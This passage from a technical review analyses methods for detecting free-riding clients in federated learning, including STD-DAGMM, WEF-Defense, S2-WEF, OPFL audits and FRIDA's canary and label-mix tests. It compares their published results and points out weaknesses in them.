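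4. A second network fits a Gaussian mixture to all the clients' lists, describing them as a few bell-shaped clusters.
5. Each client receives an energy, which is high if its list is improbable under the mixture. Clients with much more energy than the majority are suspects.

The energy is the negative logarithm of a probability density:

E(z) = −log Σₖ φₖ · N(z; μₖ, Σₖ)

Here φₖ is the share of cluster k in the mixture, μₖ is the cluster's centre and Σₖ describes its spread. With one cluster and one feature, the energy is a constant plus half the square of the client's distance from the centre, measured in standard deviations. This second term is 0.5 for a client one standard deviation away and 12.5 for a client five away.

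The two networks train together, so the autoencoder learns a compression that also suits the mixture.

Lin and colleagues added the standard deviation because forged updates with small values can look normal. When they tested an autoencoder alone against a free-rider that sent random weights drawn from too narrow a range, the free-rider had the smallest reconstruction error of all 100 clients. They suspect that an update made of tiny values is easy to memorise. DAGMM caught the same free-rider, perhaps because cosine distance ignores size and a random vector points in an unusual direction.

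When a free-rider uses delta weights, the direction of its update no longer reveals it. At a server learning rate (η) of 0.3, the forged update is small and points in the right direction, and DAGMM missed it in round 5. But the update's standard deviation was far below that of any honest update, which suggested adding standard deviation as a feature. At η = 1, the standard deviation did not help before round 10, but DAGMM found the free-rider from the other features. The detector that combines DAGMM with the standard deviation caught the free-rider at all four learning rates tested, from 0.3 to 1.

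### The original tests

Lin and colleagues ran the detector in round 5, near the start of training, and in round 80, when the digit model had almost converged. With one free-rider among 100 clients, STD-DAGMM gave the free-rider clearly the highest energy whether it submitted random weights, delta weights or delta weights with noise. A wide range of thresholds would have separated it from the honest clients. STD-DAGMM also detected the first two attacks when each honest client held examples of only one or two digits.

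The result for delta weights with noise is hard to explain. Plain DAGMM missed the forged update completely in both rounds, but adding standard deviation as a feature made it stand out, even though the noise had given it about the same standard deviation as honest updates. The feature may help in combination with the others, for example if honest updates with that standard deviation usually have a different reconstruction error. Lin and colleagues do not investigate this.

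In both rounds, with 20 free-riders using the same forgery, any threshold low enough to catch all of them also caught some of the 80 honest clients. Lin and colleagues compared the detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen free-rider has more energy than a randomly chosen honest client. STD-DAGMM had a higher AUC than DAGMM in both rounds and at every share of free-riders tested, but both AUCs fell as the share grew.

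Chen and colleagues write that a suitable threshold is hard to choose once free-riders exceed 20% of clients, but they were reviewing earlier work and did not test STD-DAGMM themselves. Lin and colleagues' experiment also had 20% free-riders, so the claim is probably based on that result and is not separate evidence.

### Later tests

Zhu and colleagues put one advanced free-rider among 50 honest clients with IID digit data, and the free-rider's DAGMM energy stayed within the honest clients' range. They used plain DAGMM, although STD-DAGMM, which adds the standard deviation of each update as a feature, had existed for two years. That feature might not have helped much, since the advanced attack also matches the standard deviation of honest updates.

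Recasens and colleagues did test STD-DAGMM, on 100 clients with IID photographs and a small network of 500,000 parameters. The table gives F1 scores, with the score for flagging everyone as a baseline:

| Free-riders | Forgery | Length | Standard deviation | STD-DAGMM | Flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Disguised | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 10 | Delta weights with noise | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
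| 10 | Advanced | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| 20 | Disguised | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 20 | Delta weights with noise | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 20 | Advanced | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 40 | Disguised | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| 40 | Delta weights with noise | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| 40 | Advanced | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.57 |

In eight of the nine rows, the standard deviation alone did better than STD-DAGMM, which includes it. With 40 free-riders, STD-DAGMM caught almost none, probably because the mixture in this test had three clusters and 40 similar forgeries are enough to form their own cluster. The detector then learns that such updates are common and assigns them low energy.

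The gap in the middle of the table between 0.76 for length and 0.49 for standard deviation is odd, because the two should rank clients almost identically. The figures may come from separate runs or from updates whose entries did not average close to zero. Differences of that size between other rows also deserve some caution.

The autoencoder's size is another problem. Its first layer in this test had 128 units, each connected to every parameter of the shared model, which makes 64 million connections to train on 100 updates. A network that large could memorise the updates, including the forged ones. For AlexNet, with 62 million parameters, the first layer alone would need almost eight billion connections. Recasens and colleagues say they ran the detector only in the smaller experiments because of its memory demand. An operator could compress only part of the model, but a forger would then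 need to imitate only that part.

Nakamura compared STD-DAGMM with other detectors in federations of ten clients, one of which stopped training from the third round. On IID income records, it scored 0.97 against disguised free-riding but 0.075 against delta weights, below the score of about 0.18 that flagging every client would have earned. On IID digits, the task on which Lin and colleagues had reported success, it averaged only 0.22 to 0.59, depending on the forgery. On photographs in a hundred classes, its averages ranged from 0.66 to 0.98.

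The averages also hide large differences between runs. On IID photographs in ten classes, the score against random weights averaged 0.788 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.414. Four runs at about 0.97 and one at about 0.05 would produce those figures. An operator trains the model once and would not know which kind of run it was.

Nakamura suggests that a shift after pre-training may be partly responsible. The detector learned from honest clients' updates, but the experiment then redistributed the data among the clients, so the honest updates in the test differed from those it had learned. This could happen in practice whenever a hospital's patients change or a new member joins. However, the shift probably does not explain most of the failures. Redistributing IID data changes little, yet several of the lowest scores came from IID data, while scores on non-IID photographs in a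 hundred classes were 0.75 or more.

The studies also disagree about how to train STD-DAGMM. Lin and colleagues assume that the server keeps no history, and they train the detector on the same updates it is judging, including forged ones. Chen and colleagues and Nakamura say it needs to be pre-trained on honest updates. The original procedure is at least possible with 100 clients, but ten clients provide only ten examples per round. Pre-training avoids this shortage if the operator already knows which clients are honest, but the detector is meant to find that out.

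### Variants of DAGMM

Later researchers have kept the basic design and changed the inputs or added other evidence. In *Delta-DAGMM*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) changed how the detector prepares and compresses updates. They report an average precision of 98.42% and an average F1 of 98.36% on two types of large dataset, both better than plain DAGMM. But STD-DAGMM also did very well in its first tests, and a detector can have a high average score even if it nearly always misses one kind of forgery.

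In *FRAD*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) combine DAGMM with an estimate of each client's contribution to detect free-riders in networks of connected devices. According to Nakamura, this estimate uses information about data quality, computing resources and which clients recommend one another. Recasens and colleagues say the extra evidence improves detection when many clients are free-riders, where energy alone fails. Such evidence could expose an anonymous free-rider with no data or hardware, but it might miss a selfish free-rider, which has both. Free-riders who cooperate could presumably also recommend each other.

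*ZeTFRi* (Edirimannage, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) targets dynamic free-riders with a framework based on "zero trust", the security principle that a system should keep verifying its members after admitting them. According to Nakamura, the framework requires pre-training on honest behaviour and a proxy dataset at the server, a set of examples resembling the clients' own, which it uses to assess the quality of their data. Many federations cannot provide such a dataset.

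Because of these extra requirements, Nakamura left FRAD and ZeTFRi out of the experiments and used STD-DAGMM to represent the family. Recasens and colleagues did the same with FRAD. STD-DAGMM's poor results are therefore not direct evidence against either variant, but they raise the question of how much of a variant's success comes from DAGMM and how much from the additional information.

### Contribution estimates without validation data

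A server can estimate how much each client contributes and suspect those with the lowest estimates, instead of looking for anomalies. Federations that tie rewards to contribution need such an estimate anyway. Many methods test each client's model on validation data, but some use only the updates.

The RFFL reputation scheme measures the cosine between each client's update and the combined update. This favours free-riders who submit delta weights, which copy the previous round's combined update. Chen and colleagues tested RFFL with one free-rider among ten clients and recorded the accuracy of the best model the free-rider could obtain. On IID digits, a free-rider using delta weights reached 87.74%, against 98.05% with no defence. On photographs in ten classes, RFFL limited it to 20.59%, against 86.45% with no defence. Low accuracy does not always mean that the free-rider was detected. On the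 digit task, a free-rider submitting random weights reached only 10.75% even with no defence, apparently because the noise ruined the model for everybody.

Similarity to the average can also undervalue an honest client with rare data. Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy*, measure the variety within an update instead. They look only at the final layer of a classifier, where each class has its own row of weights. If M is the update to that layer, the server computes the matrix MMᵀ and divides it by its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. The eigenvalues p₁, p₂ and so on then add up to 1, and show how the update's energy (here, its squared size) is divided among independent directions. The entropy is

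S = −Σⱼ pⱼ · log pⱼ

With four classes, an update spread evenly over four directions has an entropy of log 4, or 1.39. If 97% of it lies in one direction and 1% in each of the others, the entropy is 0.17. A client with examples of many classes tends to change the final layer in many directions, so its update should have higher entropy than that of a client with only one or two.

One version of the method, SpectralFed, uses this entropy to weight clients in the average. The other, SpectralFuse, combines the entropy with the cosine between the client's and the global final-layer updates, calculated class by class, and relies more on whichever measure ranks the clients more consistently over time. Ukaye and colleagues compared the resulting weights with the accuracy each client reached by training alone. For SpectralFuse, the correlation was between 0.80 and 0.97 on several non-IID divisions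 of photographs in ten classes. It was only 0.40 on handwritten characters with a natural division among 100 clients, so a low weight there is weak evidence about an individual client.

Their free-rider test used five clients, one of which had very little data and duplicated it to reach the average dataset size. They ran the test five times, with a different client as the free-rider each time, and flagged outliers by their distance from the median. Both versions identified the free-rider with high accuracy in the middle and later parts of training. In the first 50 of 200 rounds, they caught it less often and sometimes flagged an honest client, probably because the clients' weights had not yet moved apart. A free-rider can keep every model it receives before it is detected, so late detection may deny it little more than the final improvements.

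The free-rider in this test does train, so it resembles the small clinic with forty scans more than a client that forges updates. For clients that do no training, Ukaye and colleagues rely on a simple check of the update's length, which catches all-zero updates but not the other forgeries.

Entropy alone could even score a forger above an honest client. Random noise spreads almost evenly over all directions, so its entropy is close to the maximum, and dividing by the trace hides whether the noise is the wrong size. Delta weights average everyone's updates, so they cover every class that any client holds. The cosine in SpectralFuse should lower the score of pure noise but raise that of delta weights. Ukaye and colleagues tested neither forgery, and until somebody does, a high entropy score is poor evidence that a client has trained.

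## Detecting free-riders by how their weights moved during training

The statistical checks compare finished updates, which a forger can make look right. The training itself is harder to fake, because an honest client's weights pass through a series of intermediate values and most forgers have only a starting point and an end point. WEF-Defense, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2022, requires every client to send the server a summary of how its weights changed during training along with its update.

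This detection method relies on training data activating some neurons strongly and others hardly at all. The weights attached to the active neurons keep moving, while the rest stay nearly still. A free-rider forging an update without data doesn't know which weights should have moved.

### The weight-evolving-frequency matrix

The summary covers only the penultimate layer of the network. Chen and colleagues chose it because weights near the output have the most influence on the final classification. After each local step, usually one pass through its data, the client measures how far every weight in that layer has moved. It then adds one to the count of each weight that moved more than the average:

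F(j, k) = number of local steps in which |change in weight (j, k)| > average |change| over the layer

The result is the weight-evolving-frequency matrix, or WEF matrix. Its entries run from 0 to the number of local steps. The client recalculates the average at every step because the weights move more early in training than later.

Suppose the layer has four weights, a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, and an honest client takes three local steps:

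| Step | a | b | c | d | Average | Moved more than average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 | a, d |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | a, c |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | a |
| Whole round | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 | a |

The honest client's matrix is (3, 0 / 1, 1), with the slash separating the rows. Suppose a free-rider uses delta weights, and the last global change happens to equal the honest client's total change. The two updates are identical, but the free-rider has no intermediate steps to count. It can only see that weight a moved more than average over the whole round, so it gives a the full count of 3 and every other weight 0, which makes its matrix (3, 0 / 0, 0).

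### The deviation score

The server compares the matrices using three measures. For each client it calculates the average Euclidean distance to the other clients' matrices (Dis), the average cosine similarity with them (Cos), and the mean of the client's own entries (Avg). It then measures how far the client is from the mean of all clients on each of these. Chen and colleagues don't spell out this last step, but Nakamura (2026), in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, a version of the cross-silo paper with different experiments, writes it as

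Dev(i) = |Dis(i) − mean Dis| / Σⱼ |Dis(j) − mean Dis| + the same for Cos + the same for Avg

Adding two more honest clients to the example gives these scores:

| Client | Matrix | Dis | Cos | Avg | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest A | 3, 0 / 1, 1 | 1.14 | 0.95 | 1.25 | 0.93 |
| Honest B | 3, 0 / 2, 1 | 1.55 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 0.28 |
| Honest C | 3, 0 / 1, 2 | 1.55 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 0.28 |
| Free-rider | 3, 0 / 0, 0 | 1.96 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

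The server flags every client whose score is within 0.05 of the highest, which here is only the free-rider. Client A gets the second-highest score because it is unusually close to the others. The formula uses absolute differences, so it gives a high score to a very typical client as well as an odd one.

More seriously, the threshold flags at least one client in every round, even if nobody is free-riding, because some client always has the highest score.

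WEF-Defense also sums each client's matrices over all rounds so far, which should make a small but persistent difference easier to see. The server then trains separate models for the suspected free-riders and for the other clients.

### Results against static free-riders

Chen and colleagues tested WEF-Defense with ten clients on three image tasks and two tasks with tabular data. The free-riders forged from the first round to the last. The table gives the accuracy of the best model the free-riders obtained using delta weights on IID data, so a lower figure means a better defence:

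| Task | 10% free-riders, no defence | 10%, WEF-Defense | 90% free-riders, no defence | 90%, WEF-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.05% | 9.52% | 95.73% | 27.22% |
| Photographs, ten classes | 86.45% | 9.42% | 65.96% | 21.12% |
| Traffic signs | 94.65% | 35.27% | 84.52% | 36.50% |
| Income records | 78.92% | 61.26% | 79.15% | 56.32% |
| Bank customers | 84.63% | 63.52% | 83.45% | 68.53% |

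The last two tasks have only two classes, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. Against a single free-rider, WEF-Defense did far better than the RFFL reputation scheme on digits, but only a few points better on traffic signs, where RFFL limited the free-rider to 39.77%.

On every task and at every free-rider share, WEF-Defense identified free-riders in the first round if they used random weights or disguised free-riding, and in the third if they used delta weights. RFFL never identified the delta-weights free-riders. WEF-Defense's two-round delay may explain the 35% on traffic signs, since a free-rider keeps whatever it received before the server separated it from the honest clients.

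The results at high shares of free-riders are hard to reconcile with the formula. Suppose five honest clients have nearly the same matrix and five free-riders all submit the same forgery. Each measure has one value for honest clients and another for free-riders, with the mean halfway between. All ten clients deviate from the mean equally, so each scores about 0.3 and the rule flags them all. With nine free-riders and one honest client, the honest client scores about 1.5 and each free-rider about 0.17, so the rule flags the honest client instead of the free-riders.

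With 90% free-riders, the server would separate the two groups and average the forgeries with one another, so the free-riders would still end up with a poor model. Their accuracy therefore can't reveal that the server has labelled the groups the wrong way round. With 50% free-riders, the formula gives no separation at all, yet Chen and colleagues report that WEF-Defense held delta-weights free-riders to 19.82% accuracy on digits. Their software may calculate the deviations differently from the formula as Nakamura gives it, which is worth checking before using the method with many free-riders.

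Chen and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack, in which a free-rider adds noise to delta weights at each local step to make the path look more like training. The noise helped very little. With the defence on, these free-riders reached between 10% and 24% on digits, about the same as with ordinary delta weights, and at most 70.05% on bank customers.

The extra work for clients is modest. One epoch took 3% to 43% longer than under FedAvg on the photographs and traffic signs. On the small tabular tasks, the relative increase was sometimes larger, but it was at most about two seconds.

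### Clients that start honestly

The early work on detection did not consider clients that change their behaviour. Lin and colleagues assumed that a free-rider forges its updates in every round, although their detector judges each round separately, so a client's past honesty does not count in its favour. In WEF-Defense it does, because the method adds up each client's matrices across rounds.

Nakamura let all ten clients train honestly for two rounds and had three of them free-ride from the third round on. On handwritten digits, WEF-Defense's F1 for detecting free-riders that used delta weights was 0.00 with IID data and 0.16 with non-IID data. Flagging all ten clients as free-riders would have scored 0.46.

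Many of the free-riders on the digit task went undetected until the end of training, even though they trained honestly in only two of the 50 rounds and forged matrices made up most of their records from the fifth round. The server kept flagging the same honest clients instead. According to Nakamura, this happens because a wrongly flagged client receives the suspects' inferior model and so trains from a worse starting point than the other honest clients. Its next matrix then looks different from theirs, and the server flags it again.

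Because of the threshold, the rule always flags at least one client, even during the two honest rounds, when no one is free-riding. At least one honest client has therefore already received the inferior model by the time the free-riders stop training.

Nakamura tried removing the two features that cause the trouble, first the accumulated record and then the separate models as well. The F1 scores against delta weights were:

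| Data | WEF-Defense | Current round only | Current round only, one model for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, IID | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Digits, non-IID | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Income, IID | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Income, non-IID | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Photographs, IID | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Photographs, non-IID | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The version with both changes scored 0.98 or 0.99 everywhere against random weights, disguised free-riding and delta weights with noise, but it still had trouble with plain delta weights. The matrix of a delta-weights forgery must be too similar to an honest one, presumably because last round's average update moved many of the same weights that honest clients are moving now. A client's honest behavior in earlier rounds can't explain the problem, because this version has no memory of them.

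This raises a question about the original results, in which WEF-Defense found every delta-weights free-rider by the third round. The accumulated record may have helped when the free-riders never trained. The free-riders in the two studies may also have filled in their matrices differently, but Chen and colleagues don't describe how theirs did it.

Free-riders that train honestly at the start can also cause errors in other detectors that use clients' past rounds. When the selfish free-riders studied by Wang and colleagues did their only real round of training first, RFFL removed up to 61.67% of the honest clients on digit data.

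### A forged path

Each client reports its own WEF matrix. The server sees the weights only before and after local training, not the steps in between, so it can't verify the counts in the matrix. In the tests so far, free-riders calculated their matrices from their forged weights, but a real free-rider could submit any matrix it liked.

Nakamura's adaptive WEF-camouflage attack fixes a visible flaw in delta weights, which produce a matrix whose entries are all either zero or the maximum. The free-rider divides the last global change into equal parts, one for each local step, and adds a little fresh noise to each part. It then counts the movements along this made-up path just as an honest client would count real ones. The resulting matrix contains intermediate values, and several free-riders no longer submit identical forgeries.

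Even with both of Nakamura's changes, WEF-Defense scored only 0.49 against this attack on IID digits, 0.08 on non-IID digits and 0.00 on non-IID income records. The attack closely resembles the adaptive attack that WEF-Defense withstood in the tests by Chen and colleagues. The main difference was that the free-riders in the new tests began as honest clients.

### How S2-WEF works

Nakamura's detector, S2-WEF (for "submitted and simulated"), uses the server's own copies of the last two global models to work out in advance what a delta-weights forger's matrix should look like. In each round:

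1. The server subtracts the previous global model from the current one and finds the weights in the penultimate layer that moved more than average. It gives these the maximum count and all others zero. This is the matrix a delta-weights free-rider would submit.
2. It scores each client's similarity to this simulated matrix. The score, γ, is the cosine between the two matrices divided by the sum of the absolute differences between their entries.
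3. It also calculates each client's deviation score from the current round's matrices, to catch forgeries that do not imitate the global model.
4. It plots the clients by their two scores, after rescaling both using the median, and tries to split them into two clusters. If the clusters aren't clearly separate, it flags nobody.
5. Otherwise, it treats the cluster farther from the median as suspicious and takes a vote. A client counts as a vote against the cluster on γ if its γ is more than 1.5 times the median, and on deviation if its deviation score is within 0.05 of the highest. If at least half of the cluster's members exceed the threshold for the same score, the server flags the whole cluster for that round.

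In the four-weight example, the simulated matrix is (3, 0 / 0, 0). Honest client A has a cosine of 0.90 with it and a total difference of 2, so its γ is 0.45. Clients B and C each have a γ of 0.27. The free-rider's matrix matches the simulated one exactly, so its total difference is zero and its γ is infinite. Nakamura's formula leaves this case undefined, so working software would need to add a small constant to the denominator.

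The division matters because honest clients' matrices can also point in nearly the same direction as the simulated one. When Nakamura used the cosine alone and decided by clustering without a vote, F1 on the income records was 0.06. Dividing the cosine by the difference raised F1 to 0.76.

A free-rider can camouflage a forged matrix by adding noise, which makes it less similar to the simulated one. Too much noise should also make it unlike the honest matrices and raise its deviation score. The free-rider has to keep both the similarity and deviation scores low without seeing the honest clients' scores.

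### Tests of S2-WEF

In the cross-silo version of Nakamura's paper, one client in ten stops training in round three. The 40 settings cover every combination of four datasets, IID or non-IID data, and five forgeries. S2-WEF's mean F1 was at least 0.90 in 39 settings and 0.861 in the other.

The other version uses three datasets but tests one and three free-riders, and adds a scenario with a different random set of free-riders each round. S2-WEF scored 0.99 or 1.00 in every test on digits, including those with delta weights and the camouflage attack. Its results were about as good when clients switched back and forth as when they switched once, as one would expect, since it evaluates each round separately.

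Nakamura reports that S2-WEF did at least as well as both STD-DAGMM and a version of WEF-Defense without the accumulated record in 112 of 120 settings. But this version of WEF-Defense still sent suspects a separate model, which Nakamura had already found to harm detection. Against random weights from three free-riders on IID digits, it scored 0.34, while the version that sent everyone the same model had scored 0.99. Some of S2-WEF's advantage therefore comes from sending everyone the same model. Its advantage against delta weights and camouflage is more convincing, because WEF-Defense failed against those attacks whether or not suspects got a separate model.

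Results were weakest on the non-IID income records. With three free-riders using camouflage, F1 was 0.89 when they switched once and 0.78 when the free-riders changed every round. Nakamura suggests that honest clients' matrices vary more on these data, and that the network's penultimate layer is too small to carry much information.

### False alarms and other limits

Nakamura also ran S2-WEF with no free-riders. Clustering alone wrongly flagged 18% to 22% of clients, and adding the vote reduced this to 7% on digits and 10% on the other two datasets. At 10%, a federation of ten honest clients loses one client's update per round on average.

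The vote doesn't help much when the suspicious cluster is small. The client with the highest deviation score always exceeds that threshold, so if it is alone in the cluster or shares it with one other client, the vote always goes against them. An honest hospital with unusual patients could easily be in that position. Excluding honest clients did little damage to the model in these tests, where accuracy without free-riders stayed within one percentage point of FedAvg's. Even so, a flag in a single round is not proof of free-riding. A client that S2-WEF flags round after round deserves more suspicion, although an honest client with unusual data may also be flagged repeatedly.

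S2-WEF needs an honest majority because it uses medians to define normal behaviour. Wang and colleagues, when proposing PASS, criticised earlier defences for assuming that malicious clients are a minority. In undefended runs by Chen and colleagues, nine delta-weights free-riders and one honest client produced a digit model with 95.73% accuracy, which is further evidence that free-riders can get a good model even when they are the majority.

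Comparing every pair of matrices also takes far more computation in large federations, because ten clients make 45 pairs while 1,000 clients make 499,500. Nakamura proposes comparing each client with a random sample of the others. The method requires all clients to use the same network architecture. Nakamura leaves federated language models to future work.

S2-WEF would probably have the most trouble with a dynamic free-rider that keeps the real matrices from its honest rounds. The free-rider could resubmit them or use them to learn what a plausible matrix looks like. Nakamura acknowledges the second possibility and suggests that the server vary which layer it asks about. The free-rider would then have to prepare matrices for many layers, which might take enough computation to make honest training more attractive. Nobody seems to have tested either the attack or the remedy.

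### Replaying a sample of the training

A server could have some of the training repeated instead of relying on the client's account. *OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this without exposing the client's data. Before training, each client publishes a cryptographic commitment to its training examples, which fixes them without revealing them. In each round, it also commits to its gradient, the raw result of a training step. The system randomly chooses which clients to audit only after they have made these commitments.

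A committee of verifiers repeats the chosen step using secure multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate on pieces of the data and none has access to all of it. The repeated gradient never matches the client's exactly, because the two calculations round numbers differently. Su and colleagues therefore measure the size of these differences in 100 honest training steps and reject a gradient if its difference is clearly larger.

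They tested this on a small image classifier and on adapters for two language models, the larger with 0.6 billion parameters. One of the attacks was a form of free-riding in which the client computed a new gradient only every second, fifth or tenth step and resubmitted the old one in between. The audit caught every reused gradient and rejected no honest one, but in these tests the committee audited every step. With random audits, detection also depends on how often the committee looks. If it audits each round with probability p, it catches a client that skips m rounds at least once with probability

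1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

A client that skips 100 of 1,000 rounds has a 63% chance of being caught at an audit rate of 1%, and over 99% at 5%. Shorter training needs more frequent audits. A client that trains for two rounds of a 50-round run and forges the other 48 has a 38% chance of being caught at a rate of 1%, and 99% at 10%.

The audits still require a lot of computation. Su and colleagues estimate that replaying all 5,000 steps of a very small network would take 1,920 seconds, with one training example per step and without counting communication. A 1% audit rate reduces this to about 19 seconds, but ordinary batches and larger networks would take far longer. Their protocol also assumes one local step per round, although they expect it to extend to several.

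Unlike WEF-Defense and S2-WEF, OPFL can work alongside secure aggregation. It would also defeat a free-rider that resubmits an old WEF matrix, because it checks the computation instead of a description of it. However, it only verifies that a gradient follows from the examples the client committed to, so a client that commits to synthetic recordings and trains on them faithfully would pass every audit.

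## Detecting free-riders by traces of the data they should have trained on

An update carries traces of the training examples that produced it. This is normally a privacy problem, since anyone who can read the traces may learn something about, for example, a hospital's patients. Recasens and colleagues use the traces as evidence that a client trained on its data. Their system, FRIDA, runs privacy attacks on clients' updates and flags clients whose updates show no sign of real training data.

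FRIDA uses two kinds of attack, with two tests of each kind. Membership inference checks whether a model was trained on a particular example, such as one patient's scan. Property inference estimates something about a whole dataset, such as the share of scans that show a fracture.

### The canary tests

To test for membership, the server needs examples that every honest client must have trained on. In each round, FRIDA's server sends all clients the same 100 labelled examples, called the canary set. Each client trains first on its own data and then on the canaries, by default three times.

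In the loss test, the server measures each submitted model's loss on the canaries. Suppose the global model gives a canary's correct label a probability of 0.6, which is a loss of 0.51. If three training passes raise the probability to 0.9, the honest client's loss falls to 0.11, while a client that never trained on the canary stays near 0.51. The server flags any client whose total loss is more than one standard deviation from the mean of all clients. The gap between honest clients and free-riders is small in early rounds because the global model improves so fast that free-riders' canary losses fall too.

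In the alignment test, the server uses gradients to compute the direction in which training on each canary alone would move the parameters. It does the same for 100 similar examples that it has kept back. In a network with far more parameters than examples, the gradients of different examples are almost at right angles to one another. A client's update is roughly a sum of the gradients of the examples it trained on, so if the client trained on the canaries, its update should point slightly towards each of them and not towards the examples kept back.

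Training on a canary only slightly raises the cosine between the client's update and that canary's gradient. Suppose that all gradients have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and that a client trains once on 4,000 examples of its own and three times on the 100 canaries. Its update has a length of √(4,000 + 100 × 3²) = 70, so its cosine with each canary's gradient is 3/70, or about 0.043. For the examples kept back, the cosine is zero. The server uses a t-test to decide whether the difference between the two sets of cosines is larger than chance would produce, and flags the client if it isn't.

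The alignment test scores each client separately, so free-riders cannot evade it by being numerous. It also favors clients with small datasets. By the same arithmetic, the update from the clinic with 40 scans would have a cosine of 0.098 with each canary, so the clinic would pass more easily than a large hospital. Checks on an update's length tend to favor clients with large datasets.

The test uses a 5% significance level, which here limits the rate of missed free-riders, not the rate of false alarms. A free-rider whose update is unrelated to the canaries will pass by chance in about one round in 20.

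The server must send new canaries in every round. If it reused them, the previous global change would already contain their traces, and a free-rider could pass the alignment test by resubmitting that change. A run of 100 rounds therefore needs 10,000 labelled examples, two and a half times as many as each client held in FRIDA's main experiments. The coordinator of a hospital federation is unlikely to have that much labelled data.

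### Estimating the label mix

The property tests need no real data at the server and no extra work from clients. The last layer of a classifier has a row of weights for each label, and training on examples of a label changes these rows in a characteristic way. The server learns this pattern by training on images of pure noise, 20 per label. To estimate a client's label mix, it finds the label that shows most strongly in the client's update, counts one example of it, subtracts the typical effect of one such example, and repeats until it has counted as many examples as the client declares.

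The consistency test compares this estimate with the one from the previous round. An honest client's data stay the same, so its estimate should vary only because of training noise. A free-rider's estimate may vary either more or less than that, depending on how the free-rider forges updates, and the server flags both cases. In the experiments, free-riders' estimates generally varied less.

The diversity test assumes that forged updates are made of noise, recycled global changes, or both. If an update is mostly noise, the estimated mix should be nearly uniform. If it is mostly a recycled global change, the estimate should resemble the mix of the whole federation. The server finds the blend of these two mixes that is closest to the client's estimate and treats the client as suspicious if the remaining error is very small.

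Suppose the federation's data are 50% fractures, 30% tumours and 20% healthy scans. An estimate of 44%, 30% and 26% is almost exactly a blend of that mix and a uniform one, with a squared error of 0.0003. An orthopaedic clinic with 70% fractures also has a mix near such a blend, so it would be a poor example of an unusual client. A cancer centre with 20% fractures, 70% tumours and 10% healthy scans is a better example, with a squared error of 0.21.

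The diversity test did well on IID data, where one would expect it to fail because every honest client's true mix of labels is close to the federation's. It did especially well on images in a hundred classes, where the server estimates the labels less accurately. Recasens and colleagues suggest that a rough estimate over many labels is more informative than a good one over a few. The test may therefore be responding to some other regularity in the last layer of real updates rather than to the labels. If so, it is closer to the statistical checks than its description implies, and a forger who identified the regularity might be able to imitate it.

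### How well the tests worked

Recasens and colleagues used small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and in a hundred (CIFAR-100), and ran every experiment five times. Each client went through its own data once per round. They tested disguised free-riding, delta weights with noise, and the advanced attack. The first table gives F1 scores for a federation of eight clients, one of which used the advanced attack. Flagging all eight clients as free-riders would score 0.22.

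| Data | Canary loss | Canary alignment | Consistency | Diversity | Update length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classes, IID | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Ten classes, moderately non-IID | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Ten classes, strongly non-IID | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Hundred classes, IID | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Hundred classes, moderately non-IID | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
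| Hundred classes, strongly non-IID | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The mean of 0.11 is probably a misprint. The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.67, which is impossible for scores between 0 and 1 with that mean, so the two numbers may be swapped.

The diversity test was nearly perfect with a hundred classes. With ten, results were mixed, and on moderately non-IID data the length of the update detected free-riders better than any of FRIDA's tests. Against the two simpler forgeries, length scored 0.91 or more on IID and moderately non-IID data, and the diversity test never beat it. The diversity test did better on strongly non-IID data with ten classes, where it scored 1.00 against disguised free-riding and length scored 0.58. The paper's claim that FRIDA matches or outperforms simple statistics in nearly all scenarios is too strong, since even the best of its four tests did worse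 than the length check in several settings.

With 100 clients, IID data in ten classes and a much smaller network, the ranking changed:

| Free-riders | Forgery | Canary loss | Canary alignment | Consistency | Diversity | Better of length and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Disguised | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 10 | Delta weights with noise | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
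| 10 | Advanced | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 20 | Disguised | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20 | Delta weights with noise | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 20 | Advanced | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 40 | Disguised | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 40 | Delta weights with noise | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 40 | Advanced | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

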